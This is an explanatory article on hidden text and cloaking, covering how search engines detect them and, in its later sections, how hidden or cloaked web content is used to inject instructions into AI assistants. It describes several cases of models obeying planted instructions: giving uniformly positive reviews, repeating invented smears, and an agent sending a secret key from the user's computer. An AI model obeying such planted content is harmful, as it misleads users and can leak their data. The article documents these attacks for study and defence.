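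These figures include false alarms and leave out misses. If the detector made errors at the same rate as in the test, the true share c of cloaked search results would satisfy

```
0.82 × c + 0.009 × (1 − c) = 0.117
```

which gives about 13.3%. For the ads, the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out and the figure stays at 4.9%. The correction is only as good as its assumption, and weight-loss ads may be easier or harder to classify than counterfeit handbags.

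As in 2011, the researchers chose subjects where they expected to find cloaking, so the percentages don't apply to searches for things like recipes or train times. The 11.7% is close to the 9.4% for drugs on Google five years before, but the products, the detector and the definition of cloaking had all changed, so the two figures can't show whether cloaking had grown. Google had presumably removed some cloaked pages before the researchers collected their sample, in which case they measured only the cloaking it had missed. They also did not track how soon Google took the ads down.

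The most common check was whether the visitor's browser ran scripts. The researchers estimated that 22.4% of the cloaked search results and 49.6% of the cloaked ads depended on it. The estimates for recognising Google's address or user agent were 14.3% and 20.7%, and for requiring a click 10.6% and 18.0%. Only about 6% of the search results and 5% of the ads depended on the referring page, although all six leading packages could check it. Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to keep adding checks, and proposed comparing pages inside real users' browsers as a longer-term solution.

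About two-thirds of the cloaked search results redirected visitors to another address, but 61% of the cloaked ads changed the content at the same address. Wang and Ma's scanner compared only the addresses where visitors ended up, so it would have missed those ads.

Wang's dissertation describes a form of cloaking that was common on sites promoting counterfeit luxury goods in 2013 and 2014. A script opened the shop in an iframe, a frame that displays one web page inside another, and stretched it over the whole window. The visitor saw a shop selling Louis Vuitton bags, while the original page, full of keywords, lay underneath. The server could send everyone the same file without having to recognise Googlebot, so comparing the files sent to visitors and crawlers would reveal nothing. Wang had to write a second crawler that ran the scripts and looked for frames that filled the page or measured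 more than 800 pixels in both width and height. The method relied on the assumption that search engines did not do the same for the whole web, which would take a lot of computing.

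## Search engines that render the page, 2014 to the present

Wang searched for full-window frames on the assumption that search engines did not run scripts across the whole web, which was already becoming less true. In May 2014 Google announced in *Understanding web pages better* that for the past few months its indexing system had been running the scripts and applying the stylesheets of "a substantial number of web pages". Before that, it had looked only at the raw text in the server's response. Google made the change because searchers could not find text that scripts supplied, and the announcement does not mention spam. But a crawler that works out how a page looks has much of the information needed to find hidden text.

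### From a text browser to Chromium

Google's guidelines had long told site owners to examine their pages in Lynx, a text-only browser, because most crawlers saw much the same thing (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Guidelines*, 2014). Google replaced this advice in October 2014. Far (2014), announcing the change, wrote that a modern browser was now the better comparison. The new guideline asked owners to let Googlebot download their scripts, stylesheets and images. Far warned that blocking scripts or stylesheets in robots.txt "directly harms" Google's rendering and indexing of a page and could lower its ranking.

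In 2003, optimisers had wondered what would happen if a spammer blocked the stylesheet that hid the keywords. Under Google's 2014 guideline, the spammer now risked losing some of the ranking that the keywords were meant to bring. Google still could not read a blocked stylesheet, however, and it did not say that it regarded blocking as a sign of spam.

Google's rendering software then became outdated. Google (2019) disclosed that it had been using Chrome 41, a version from 2015, so a page built with newer features could work for visitors but break for Googlebot. In May 2019, *The new evergreen Googlebot* (Splitt, 2019) announced a move to version 74 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. This added support for more than 1,000 features, and Google promised regular updates.

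In 2018 Microsoft's Bing said that its crawler, Bingbot, could generally run JavaScript, but that it was difficult to do so on every page of every site while limiting the number of requests. In October 2019 Canel announced in *The new evergreen Bingbot simplifying SEO by leveraging Microsoft Edge* that Bing would render pages with Microsoft's Edge browser, which was then moving to Chromium. Bing planned to switch sites over gradually during the following months.

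Googlebot queues even pages without JavaScript for rendering, as Search Engine Land reported when Google clarified the point. Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates the clarification to December 2025. Queuing pages without scripts matters for hidden text because a stylesheet alone can put white text on a white background.

### What a detector can measure

Software that inspects a rendered page can take its measurements from the browser engine. The measurements described here follow from how browsers draw pages, and Google and Bing have not said exactly which of them they use.

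The detector first waits for the scripts to finish and reads the final style of each element. One rule may make a paragraph's text black, a later rule may make it white, and a script may then turn it grey. The browser engine has already worked out which color applies, which a program that reads the code would have to do itself.

Font sizes are often relative. Suppose a page's normal text is 16 pixels high, and a spammer puts keywords in a box set to 20% of the surrounding size, inside another box set to 20%. The keywords end up 16 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 pixels high. A scan of the stylesheet could miss this because neither rule gives a size in pixels, but the browser engine calculates the final size.

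Opacity, the degree to which an element covers what lies behind it, multiplies in the same way. Black text in two nested boxes, each with an opacity of 0.1, is only 1% opaque. On a white background, each of its three colour values becomes

```
0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 255 ≈ 252
```

so the visitor sees (252, 252, 252), which is almost white, although the stylesheet declares the text black.

The rendering engine supplies the coordinates, width and height of every box, so the detector can check whether a visitor could scroll to any part of the text. Text indented by minus 9,000 pixels, like the links on WordPress.org, fails this check no matter how the spammer moved it there.

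The detector must also check whether anything covers the text. It can pick several points inside the text's box and look up the topmost element at each. If an opaque image covers all of them, visitors cannot see the text.

### Calculating contrast

To decide whether a final colour is too close to its background, a detector can use a formula from the accessibility guidelines of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web. Designers use it to check that people with poor eyesight can read a page. It first divides each colour value by 255 to get a number c between 0 and 1, then converts c to an amount of light:

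```
light = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4
```

Very dark values use c / 12.92 instead. The formula then combines red, green and blue into a single brightness, L, and compares the two colours:

```
L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue
contrast = (L of lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of darker colour + 0.05)
```

Take white text on a background of #FEFEFE, which is web code for (254, 254, 254). White has an L of 1. For the background, c is 254/255, or 0.9961, which converts to 0.9911. All three colour values are equal and the weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.9911:

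```
contrast = (1 + 0.05) / (0.9911 + 0.05) ≈ 1.01
```

Two identical colours have a contrast ratio of 1, and black on white has a ratio of 21. The W3C asks for at least 4.5 for text of ordinary size. The nearly transparent black text has a ratio of about 1.03, and pale grey small print at (230, 230, 230) on white has 1.25. A detector that flags text below 1.1, for example, would catch the nearly transparent text but not the small print.

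That limit would also flag bright yellow text on white, which scores only 1.07 because pure yellow is nearly as bright as white. Yellow text is hard to read, but a visitor can still see it. A simpler test, which adds up the differences in red, green and blue, gives 255 out of 765 for yellow on white and only 3 for white on #FEFEFE. A detector that flags text only when both measures are very low would not flag the yellow text but would still catch the white text on #FEFEFE.

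### Honest pages that fail the checks

Each of these measurements also flags legitimate pages. squirrelscan's *Hidden text and links*, documentation for a website-auditing program, notes that most hiding is legitimate. The program exempts text for screen readers and sections that stay closed until a visitor opens them. The table pairs each trick with a check that would expose it and an honest page that could fail it.

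| Hiding trick | Check on the rendered page | Honest page that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| White or nearly white text on white | Contrast between the final colours | A white caption on a dark photograph that did not load |
| Opacity of zero, or close to it | Opacity multiplied through all enclosing boxes | Text that fades in as the visitor scrolls |
| Font size of zero, or close to it | Final height in pixels | A button that shows an icon and shrinks its text label to nothing |
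| Text moved off the screen | Coordinates compared with the area a visitor can reach | A "skip to content" link for people who use a keyboard |
| Text behind an image | Uppermost element at several points | A slideshow with its slides stacked on top of each other |
| Text with "display: none" | Elements in the code that are missing from the render tree | A closed accordion or dialog box |
| Link on a single hyphen | Number of characters and size of the clickable area | A footnote number |
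| Page covered by a full-window frame | Size and position of frames after scripts have run | A booking form supplied by another company |
| Redirection by script | Address at which the browser ends up | A shop that has moved to a new domain |

Rendering helps most against the tricks in the last two rows of the table, including the one on BMW's doorway pages, because checks that only read code missed them. Google now advises some sites to use a script to redirect visitors from missing products to an error page, which makes sense only if Googlebot follows the redirect.

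Text hidden for honest reasons is harder to deal with. If a detector exempted the style rules normally used for screen-reader text, a spammer could copy those rules to hide 60 keywords. As with *Trouw*'s list, the words would be better evidence of spam than the styles.

### What Google has disclosed

Google has documented that it downloads stylesheets, runs scripts and indexes the rendered page. It has also stated that it uses automated systems to look for breaches of its spam policies. It probably uses a program to check the rendered page for hidden text, but this is an inference from those two statements.

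*Hidden text detection for search result scoring* (Ciccolo and Flaster, 2016) describes a method for which Google first sought a patent in May 2012, two years before it announced that it rendered pages. The software builds one tree of everything in a page's code and another of what a browser would display, then compares them. It adds text that appears only in the first tree to an index of hidden text. White text on a white background appears in both trees, so the software also counts text as hidden if its colour matches the background or its font is below a set size.

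Much of the patent concerns search snippets. If a page lists cars in a menu that opens when the mouse passes over it, a searcher who clicks on a snippet quoting that list may not find the words on the page. The software therefore gives hidden text a lower weight when it chooses what to quote, by 10 points in one example. Google's application of the same title (2015) also suggests taking off 5 points when a page has more than twenty hidden words. The software can also lower the page's score in the results.

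This method can treat a car dealer's menu and a spammer's keywords alike, without determining why anyone hid the text, because a mistake would only give the dealer a different snippet or perhaps a slightly lower ranking. As with the earlier patent by Schneider and Cutts, a grant does not prove that Google used the method.

### What the renderer leaves out

Googlebot does not reproduce everything a visitor's browser does. Google's *Inside Googlebot* (March 2026) describes several differences, some of which spammers could use to hide text.

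The renderer does not request images or videos, although Google had asked site owners in 2014 to let it download images. Its output therefore shows that a picture lies behind some text, but not whether the picture is black or white. A check that used only this output would miss black text on a black photograph, as the checks of the early 2000s did. Google collects pictures separately for image search and could combine them with the renderer's output, but the article does not mention doing so.

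The renderer does not fetch fonts. A site can supply its own font file, and a spammer could make one in which every letter is blank. Visitors would then see empty space where a renderer using a substitute font would display ordinary words.

Googlebot also stops after the first 2 megabytes of a page and treats that part as the complete file. If a script beyond that point hid a block of keywords, visitors' browsers would run it but Google's would not. This is probably rare, since few pages come near the limit and one that did so without good reason would look odd.

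The renderer also keeps no data between requests, so it always looks like a new visitor and would never pass the cookie check in the cloaking software that Invernizzi and colleagues bought.

Outdated files can also cause errors. Google keeps copies of stylesheets and scripts to save requests, and it warns that it may use outdated ones. If a site owner corrects a rule that accidentally hid text, Google might still count the old rule against the page for a while.

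### When the server has already chosen the page

All these measurements apply only to the page the server sends. If the server recognises Googlebot and sends it the page about running shoes, rendering that page, however accurately, will not reveal that other visitors get a different one.

Crawlers are no harder to recognise than before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Old BingBot User-Agent To Stop Being Used In Fall 2022* (2022) shows that Bing's rendering crawler still has "bingbot/2.0" in its user agent, next to a Chrome version number. Google's renderer also uses Googlebot to download stylesheets and scripts, according to Google's *Crawling December* (2024). A server could therefore send everyone the same HTML, but give Googlebot a stylesheet that makes the keywords black and give visitors one that makes them white. To detect this, a search engine would have to render both copies and compare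 them, because the HTML is identical and Googlebot's rendered copy contains no hidden text.

For several years search engines encouraged sites to send crawlers a separate copy of their pages. In 2018, according to Search Engine Journal, Bing advised site owners to use dynamic rendering, which means detecting Bingbot's user agent, running the page's scripts on their own server and sending the crawler the finished HTML. According to *Dynamic rendering as a workaround*, Google no longer recommends the technique because it complicates a site, but still generally does not treat it as cloaking if the two versions have similar content. Google does consider it cloaking if a site shows users a page about cats and crawlers a page about dogs.

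The equipment is the same in both cases, so a search engine that wants to catch the deception still has to visit without identifying itself as a crawler. Google's 2026 article mentions only requests that identify themselves as Googlebot.

### Text behind a click

A typical accordion has its text in the HTML from the start, but a style rule hides it until the visitor opens the panel, so Google can read the text without clicking. Other pages request text from the server only when someone clicks. Google's guide to JavaScript describes loading a page and running its scripts but does not mention clicking buttons, and it says Google cannot index content missing from the rendered HTML.

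The second case hurts honest site owners because Google never sees the text. Microsoft's *Optimizing your content for inclusion in AI search answers* similarly warns that AI systems may not render content inside tabs and expandable menus.

Some of the cloaked pages that Invernizzi and colleagues found used a click to distinguish human visitors from crawlers. A script could also display keywords until the visitor first moves the mouse, then delete them. A renderer that never simulates mouse movement would record those keywords as visible text.

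### The policy in force

As of November 2026, Google's policy treated text as hidden-text spam only if its sole purpose was to manipulate search engines and visitors could not easily see it. Google's examples include white text on a white background, text behind an image, text moved off the screen with CSS, text with a font size or opacity of 0, and a link on one small character.

Accordions, tabs, slideshows and tooltips remain exempt, as does text available only to screen readers, if the site owner intends it to help the people who use them.

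Google's cloaking policy also depends on intent. One of its examples is a server that adds keywords only when the user agent belongs to a search engine. Google separately bans "sneaky redirects", such as showing desktop users a normal page while sending phone users to a spam site. Its rules on hacked content also cover the kind of referrer cloaking that Wang and Ma investigated in 2006.

Google has not changed the wording of its hidden-text and cloaking rules since its April 2025 policy, but it has since extended its general definition of spam to AI responses.

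The exception for paywalls lets a publisher send Googlebot a full article that only subscribers can read. Some publishers instead send the full article to Googlebot and every visitor, and use a script to hide it from people who have not paid. The article can then look like hidden text to a search engine that renders the page. Google added guidance on this design in August 2025, explaining that it had difficulty automatically telling which content was behind the paywall.

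### Ignoring the words or penalising the site

A search engine that finds hidden text can ignore it or penalize the whole site. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, has repeatedly said that Google ignores it. In 2018 he wrote that Google discounted hidden text for ranking and that he doubted sites gained anything from it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Ignore Hidden Text On A Page* (2023) quotes a later statement of his that Google's systems are "pretty good at recognizing hidden text, good at ignoring it". He added that some sites "do stupid things together with good things" and are still useful.

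If the engine in the earlier example ignored the 20 hidden copies of "apple", the page's score would fall from 5.2 to 2.0, the score for its visible words alone. The page would stay in the results. An owner who had hidden the words by accident, or inherited them from a previous designer, would lose only the 3.2 points that the hidden words had added.

Search Engine Roundtable concluded that Google no longer seemed to penalise hidden text. Under Google's policy, however, sites that break the rules "may rank lower in results or not appear in results at all", and a human review can still end in a manual action. Google has not published a rule for when it ignores hidden text and when it penalises it. Its statements suggest that software deals with most cases and can ignore hidden words on a page that is otherwise useful. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report 2020*, Google's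 staff take manual action on the small amount of spam that the automated systems miss. Google also threatens broader measures, such as removing more pages, against sites that keep trying to get round its policies.

If a search engine only ignores hidden text, its software does not have to judge intent, and a false alarm does little harm. But spammers then have no reason to stop trying. In an invented example, hidden text would earn a spammer £1,000 if it worked, and the search engine detects it 90% of the time. If the engine only ignores what it finds, the spammer's expected gain is 0.1 × £1,000 = £100, and only the effort is at risk. If it also imposes a penalty that costs the spammer £5,000 in lost business, the expected result is a loss of £4,400. A penalty deters an established business more than a spammer who can abandon one domain and register another, because that spammer would lose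 far less than £5,000.

A search engine that finds hidden text can ignore it and rank the page by its visible words. This may not work for a cloaked page, because the indexed copy may contain nothing that a visitor would see. The search engine can instead collect the version shown to visitors and rank that, or remove the page.

### SpamBrain

Google launched SpamBrain, its main automated system for detecting spam, in 2018. It describes the system as AI-based but does not explain how it works or whether it uses measurements from rendered pages.

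The published results are mostly ratios. Google (2022) reported that SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and Google (2023) reported five times as many in 2022 as in 2021, which makes an almost 30-fold increase in two years. Over the same period, Google's estimate of how much of Search was free of spam stayed at "more than 99%". These figures cannot show whether the system became much better at finding spam or there was much more spam to find. They also omit how many honest sites SpamBrain flagged by mistake, which Ntoulas and colleagues reported for their classifier in 2006.

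Google does not publish separate figures for hidden text or cloaking. The closest category it reports is hacked sites, since hackers often use both. Google said that SpamBrain played a large part in reducing hacked spam by 70% in 2021, and claimed that its detection of hacked sites improved tenfold the following year.

In 2022 Google improved SpamBrain's ability to recognise spam when Google first crawls a page, so that it could avoid indexing the page. Google normally renders a page after crawling it, so SpamBrain probably makes some of these decisions before Google knows what the page looks like. It might use the code, the links or what Google already knows about the site.

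An owner whose site falls in the rankings after an update to SpamBrain can remove the offending text. According to Google's *Spam updates*, the site may then improve if Google's automated systems detect "over a period of months" that it complies with the policies. By contrast, *Trouw*, which received a manual penalty in 2006, could ask a person at Google to review it again.

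## Hidden text and cloaking aimed at AI assistants, and the rules against them, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, site owners could use hidden text to influence language models as well as search rankings. A model may repeat a sentence hidden in white text as fact or follow it as an instruction.

### Notes to chatbots

Mark Riedl, a computer science professor, put a note on a personal website in white text on a white background, asking Bing's new chatbot to mention that Riedl was an expert on time travel. The chatbot soon did so but later stopped. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* dates the trick to March 2023.

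A biography of another computer scientist, Arvind Narayanan, on Princeton University's website ends with a request that chatbots include the word "cow" in their output. The word makes a good test because a summary of his career would have no other reason to mention a cow. Riedl's note, by contrast, combined a false claim with an instruction to repeat it, so it is unclear from Bing's answer whether the model followed the instruction or treated the claim as fact.

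Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called this kind of trick indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could leave instructions on a web page for somebody else's assistant to read, and use search optimisation to bring assistants to the page.

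The researchers tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. They put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers do not display. In one test, the chatbot answered a question about the weather, then asked about the user's work, got the user to give a name, and offered a link with the name encoded in it. In other tests, it promoted a fake gift card or gave false summaries of search results. The instructions for the name and gift card tests set only a goal, and the model generated its own methods of persuasion.

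Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed certain prompts, but it accepted similar prompts from a web page. The researchers showed that the attack was possible in individual sessions but did not measure how often it succeeded.

In 2024, Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* writer whom chatbots tended to describe unfavourably, tried using hidden text to change their responses. The Decoder reports that he added white text and coded instructions to his personal website, asking AI models to portray him favourably. To test whether models were reading the text, he included a false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. Within days chatbots were praising Roose, though he admitted that this could be a coincidence.

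### A camera with hidden reviews

The *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI then offered only to paying customers, and published the results on 24 December 2024. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper built a fake page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera on it. The test also used a control page.

The control page had no hidden text, and ChatGPT gave a normal account of its reviews. A second page contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT to return a favourable review. Search Engine Journal reports that the answers were then always entirely positive, even when the visible reviews were negative. A third page had glowing fake reviews in hidden text but no instructions, and ChatGPT's summary was again positive.

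An assistant that ignored every instruction on a page would have resisted the second page but not the third. The user had asked for a summary of the reviews, and ChatGPT's mistake was to include reviews that visitors could not see.

OpenAI did not comment on the specific test but said it used various methods to block malicious websites and was working to improve them, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*. Digital Watch also called the test the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool, overlooking the tests on Bing Chat almost two years earlier. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the *Guardian* consulted, saw a high risk that people would build websites just to manipulate chatbots, but thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

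According to The Star (2025), the *Guardian* also found that ChatGPT could return malicious code from a website. *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024), an AI-written entry in an OECD incident database, links such code to a financial scam.

### Pages that only the assistant receives

ChatGPT's search drew on Bing's results, so Search Engine Journal reasoned that Bing's spam filters should keep pages with hidden text away from ChatGPT. It added that a site might get round the filters by cloaking. The security company Tenable had found a way to do this, and had asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December, the day before the *Guardian*'s article appeared.

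Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a site that recognised OpenAI's search crawler from its requests and sent it a page with planted instructions. Everyone else, including Bing's crawler, received a harmless page. Bing could then rank the site based on the harmless page, and ChatGPT would receive the planted instructions when it followed the search result.

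Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December, and OpenAI acknowledged it two weeks later. Tenable asked for updates several times before publishing its advisory on 24 March 2025, in which it reported that there was still no fix and rated the risk as medium.

Because Bing's crawler and human visitors received the same page, a search engine that compared those two copies would have found nothing wrong.

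In October 2025 another security company, SPLX, tested cloaking that used false content but no instructions to the AI. Its researchers invented a designer called Zerphina Quortane and built an ordinary portfolio site for her. When an AI tool requested the site, the server sent a page describing Quortane as a saboteur with a history of failed projects and ethical violations. According to SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated this description, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected the inconsistency.

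The invented name made the deception easier, because presumably no other page about Quortane contradicted the site. To smear a real person this way, an attacker would need an assistant to read the false page and rely on it over everything else written about that person.

SPLX's second test used résumés from five fictional job candidates, each on a separate page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor, but the server sent AI tools a version of Natalie Carter's page with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. Atlas gave Carter 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first, ahead of a candidate with 78. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, as downloaded files, Carter's score fell to 26, the lowest of the five.

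The other four scores did not change, which suggests that the difference came from Carter's text and not from how the model received it. But SPLX published only one score per candidate for each version, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary across repeated tests.

A human recruiter might also have preferred the inflated résumé, but cloaking let Carter show the software false claims that a recruiter or former employer opening the page would not see. CyberScoop, reporting on the research, noted that scammers could similarly show shopping agents false prices or discounts.

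In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), who works at the software company JFrog, used cloaking to deliver an instruction to AI agents through an internal website with documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page with an instruction for the agent to prove its identity with a secret key from the user's computer. The agent would then receive the real documentation, so the user would see only a completed task.

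Zychlinski tested the page on Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. The paper does not give the number of attempts. AI companies have since released newer models.

The request for the key was in visible text, so a check for hidden text would not have caught it. It looked like a login step, as a phishing page does to a person.

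### False claims in plain view

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain influenced AI answers without hiding anything. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, based on a championship that did not exist. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that AI tools were repeating the claims within a day. The affected tools included ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools.

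Germain had no reason to hide the article, since hardly anyone was likely to visit the site and dispute it. An obscure false claim on such a page may work just as well unhidden. Hiding text is more useful when a page also has human readers whom the owner wants to keep. A shop would look ridiculous if its customers saw it telling AI assistants to recommend its boots above all others, and a review site that shows fake reviews to its readers risks being found out.

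### Instructions on the open web

Researchers staged all these tests. To find out what other people were planting, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, then removed false matches, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Adding data from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

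Only 1,521 of these instructions were meant to manipulate reputations, the closest equivalent to search spam. Of those, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 demanded positive reviews and 48 favoured a job candidate, with some counted in more than one group. Far more, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 were meant to steal data.

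Many of the people planting these instructions apparently wanted AI systems to go away, whereas keyword spammers wanted crawlers to read their pages. They also copied one another, and 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an instruction.

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as code comments and response headers. Of the 4,608 in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden by styles or by other elements and 236 were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers checked.

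The most common way to hide text within the page was still to give it a colour close to the background (2,397 cases), followed by covering it with something else (1,860). The colour count may be too high, because the researchers counted text as hidden if it fell below the W3C's contrast ratio of 4.5, and a person with good eyesight can often read text well below that.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 different instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 cases, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, which does not show which words a visitor can see, and 1.1% for HTML. The smallest models followed planted instructions most often, at a rate of 8% in plain text.

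This differs greatly from what the *Guardian* found. The models were different, but the instructions probably mattered too. The *Guardian*'s instruction suited both the page and the question, whereas many of the instructions on the web told the model to abandon its task and produce something irrelevant. A demand for random numbers on a shop page is easier to recognise as out of place than a request for a favourable review.

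The search for telltale phrases would also miss hidden fake reviews, because they give no instructions. If a site sent its planted instructions only to AI agents, Common Crawl would have stored the harmless page. Eight pages in a million is therefore a minimum, and it is weak evidence of how common hidden false content or cloaking is.

Google searched several Common Crawl collections in a similar way. In April 2026 it reported that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no totals, so the increase could amount to only a small number of pages. Most of the instructions it found seemed to be experiments or pranks. Google also found businesses using instructions to try to get assistants to promote them over competitors. One of these instructions was elaborate and seemed to come from an automated optimisation tool, so site owners may already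 be able to buy this kind of spam ready-made, as they could buy cloaking software a decade earlier.

Some cases were clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers raised the sites' search rankings so that AI agents would be more likely to find them, then used CSS to hide instructions on the pages.

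Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of someone using planted instructions to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates the report to 3 March 2026. The cloaked advertisements that researchers found on Google in 2016 relied on showing reviewers a different page from the one users saw, which may be unnecessary for an advertiser who can instruct the AI reviewer.

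In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a related trick that does not require the assistant to read the website. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026), companies hid instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A click opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt asking it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved this instruction, it could affect later conversations. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the risk in 2023 with a test assistant that saved a planted instruction and followed it again in a new session.

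### What Bing and Google now forbid

Between 2024 and 2026 both search companies extended their spam rules to AI answers.

| Rule | What it covers | Stated sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, by July 2024 | Page content that attempts prompt injection on language models used by Bing | Demotion or delisting |
| Bing, February 2026 | Attempts to interfere with language models used by Bing or Copilot, and language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses | Less visibility in search, less eligibility for use in AI answers, or delisting |
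| Google, May 2026 | Attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search | Lower ranking or removal from results, with a manual action possible after human review |

Bing first described its chatbot to site owners in February 2023, when it added a section on "conversation mode" to its webmaster guidelines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Updates Webmaster Guidelines* (2023). Bing later added a ban on prompt injection, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quoted on 1 July 2024 as the last item on Bing's list. The ban applied to the second of the *Guardian*'s test pages but not obviously to the third, since its fake reviews contained no instructions for the model.

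Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's 2026 rewrite turned that item into a full section called "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation". The guidelines now also cover Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and grounding, which means basing an AI answer on pages retrieved from the web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes the new sanctions, which list "reduced eligibility for grounding experiences" separately from delisting. This suggests that Bing could leave a page in its search results while making Copilot less likely to use it.

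The rewrite also broadened the rule on keyword stuffing to include "artificially engineered language", even if visitors can see it. At the same time, Bing began advising site owners who want to appear in AI answers to state facts directly, keep each page to one subject and put the essential information near the top. Site owners who follow this advice are also writing to earn citations, which Bing evidently considers acceptable if the page stays useful to people. But they would have to guess which edits Bing would treat as engineered language.

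Google made a smaller change to its spam policies on 15 May 2026. The policies had defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into "ranking content highly". The new version adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to Schwartz's comparison of the two in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above some search results, and AI Mode is a separate, more extensive form of AI search.

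Google changed only its general definition and, unlike Bing, did not add a clause on prompt injection. Its cloaking rule still refers to manipulating search rankings, so the new definition more clearly covers a site that cloaks only to influence an AI answer.

### A clarification or a warning

Search Engine Roundtable quoted Google as saying that it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Search. A Google spokesperson later denied any change in approach. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, agreed that there were no new rules.

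This is mostly right for hidden text and cloaking, because Google's existing bans already protected its search engine, which includes its AI answers. The new definition does remove some room for argument that the old one left about pages that ranked poorly but still influenced an AI answer.

Publishers who hide nothing have more reason to see the change as a warning. On the day of the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable said that common tips for getting a brand into AI answers might now break Google's rules. One tip was to publish a list of the best companies in a field with your own at the top. PPC Land had reported in May 2025 that this was enough to get the claim into AI Overviews. Such a list may be an honest opinion or an attempt at manipulation, and Google does not explain in its definition how to tell them apart.

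Lily Ray, an executive at the marketing agency Amsive, asked whether Google's guidance on "inauthentic mentions" also covered paid mentions of a brand or deals between two companies to mention each other. PPC Land treats that guidance as one of the spam policies, but Google's policy page has no rule by that name. In the passage PPC Land quotes, Google only advises site owners that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", which doesn't answer Ray's question.

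It is also unclear whether serving AI crawlers separate copies of pages counts as cloaking. Some publishers offer these copies in Markdown, a simple text format that is easier for a model to read than HTML. PPC Land reports that Google and Bing both indicated in February 2026 that this is cloaking. But a plain-text copy with the same words as the public page would seem to pass Google's test for dynamic rendering, which is that the two versions have similar content.

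### Signs of enforcement

There appears to be no public case of Bing or Google demoting a named site for planting instructions. Microsoft responded to the "Summarize with AI" buttons by adding protections to Copilot. These protections can stop an instruction from working but do not penalise the site responsible.

Google released a spam update in March 2026 that took less than a day to complete, but did not say what kind of spam it targeted. It released another in June, a month after the policy change, but the timing alone does not show that the June update was related to AI answers.

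Within a week of the policy change, Ray repeated Germain's experiment and got Google to tell people that a fellow optimiser was good at building sandcastles. Ray also had the impression that Google and ChatGPT had begun quietly leaving companies out of AI answers for suspected self-promotion. If so, the companies may not know they have been penalised.

PPC Land expects enforcement to lag behind the policy, as it has before. In March 2024, Google announced its rule against site reputation abuse, which means publishing other people's content on an established site to exploit that site's ranking. Google's staff began taking manual action that May, and the company was still developing automated detection in 2025.

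## Which search countermeasures work for AI assistants

An AI company can build search engines' checks into its own assistant rather than wait for Google or Bing to penalise a site. But search engines developed those checks under easier conditions. A search engine can recheck a page over several days before acting, while an assistant has to answer in seconds. Search spammers also had to hold a high ranking long enough to attract visitors, whereas someone who wants to steal a password through an AI agent may need the agent to obey only one instruction.

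### Leaving out what a visitor cannot see

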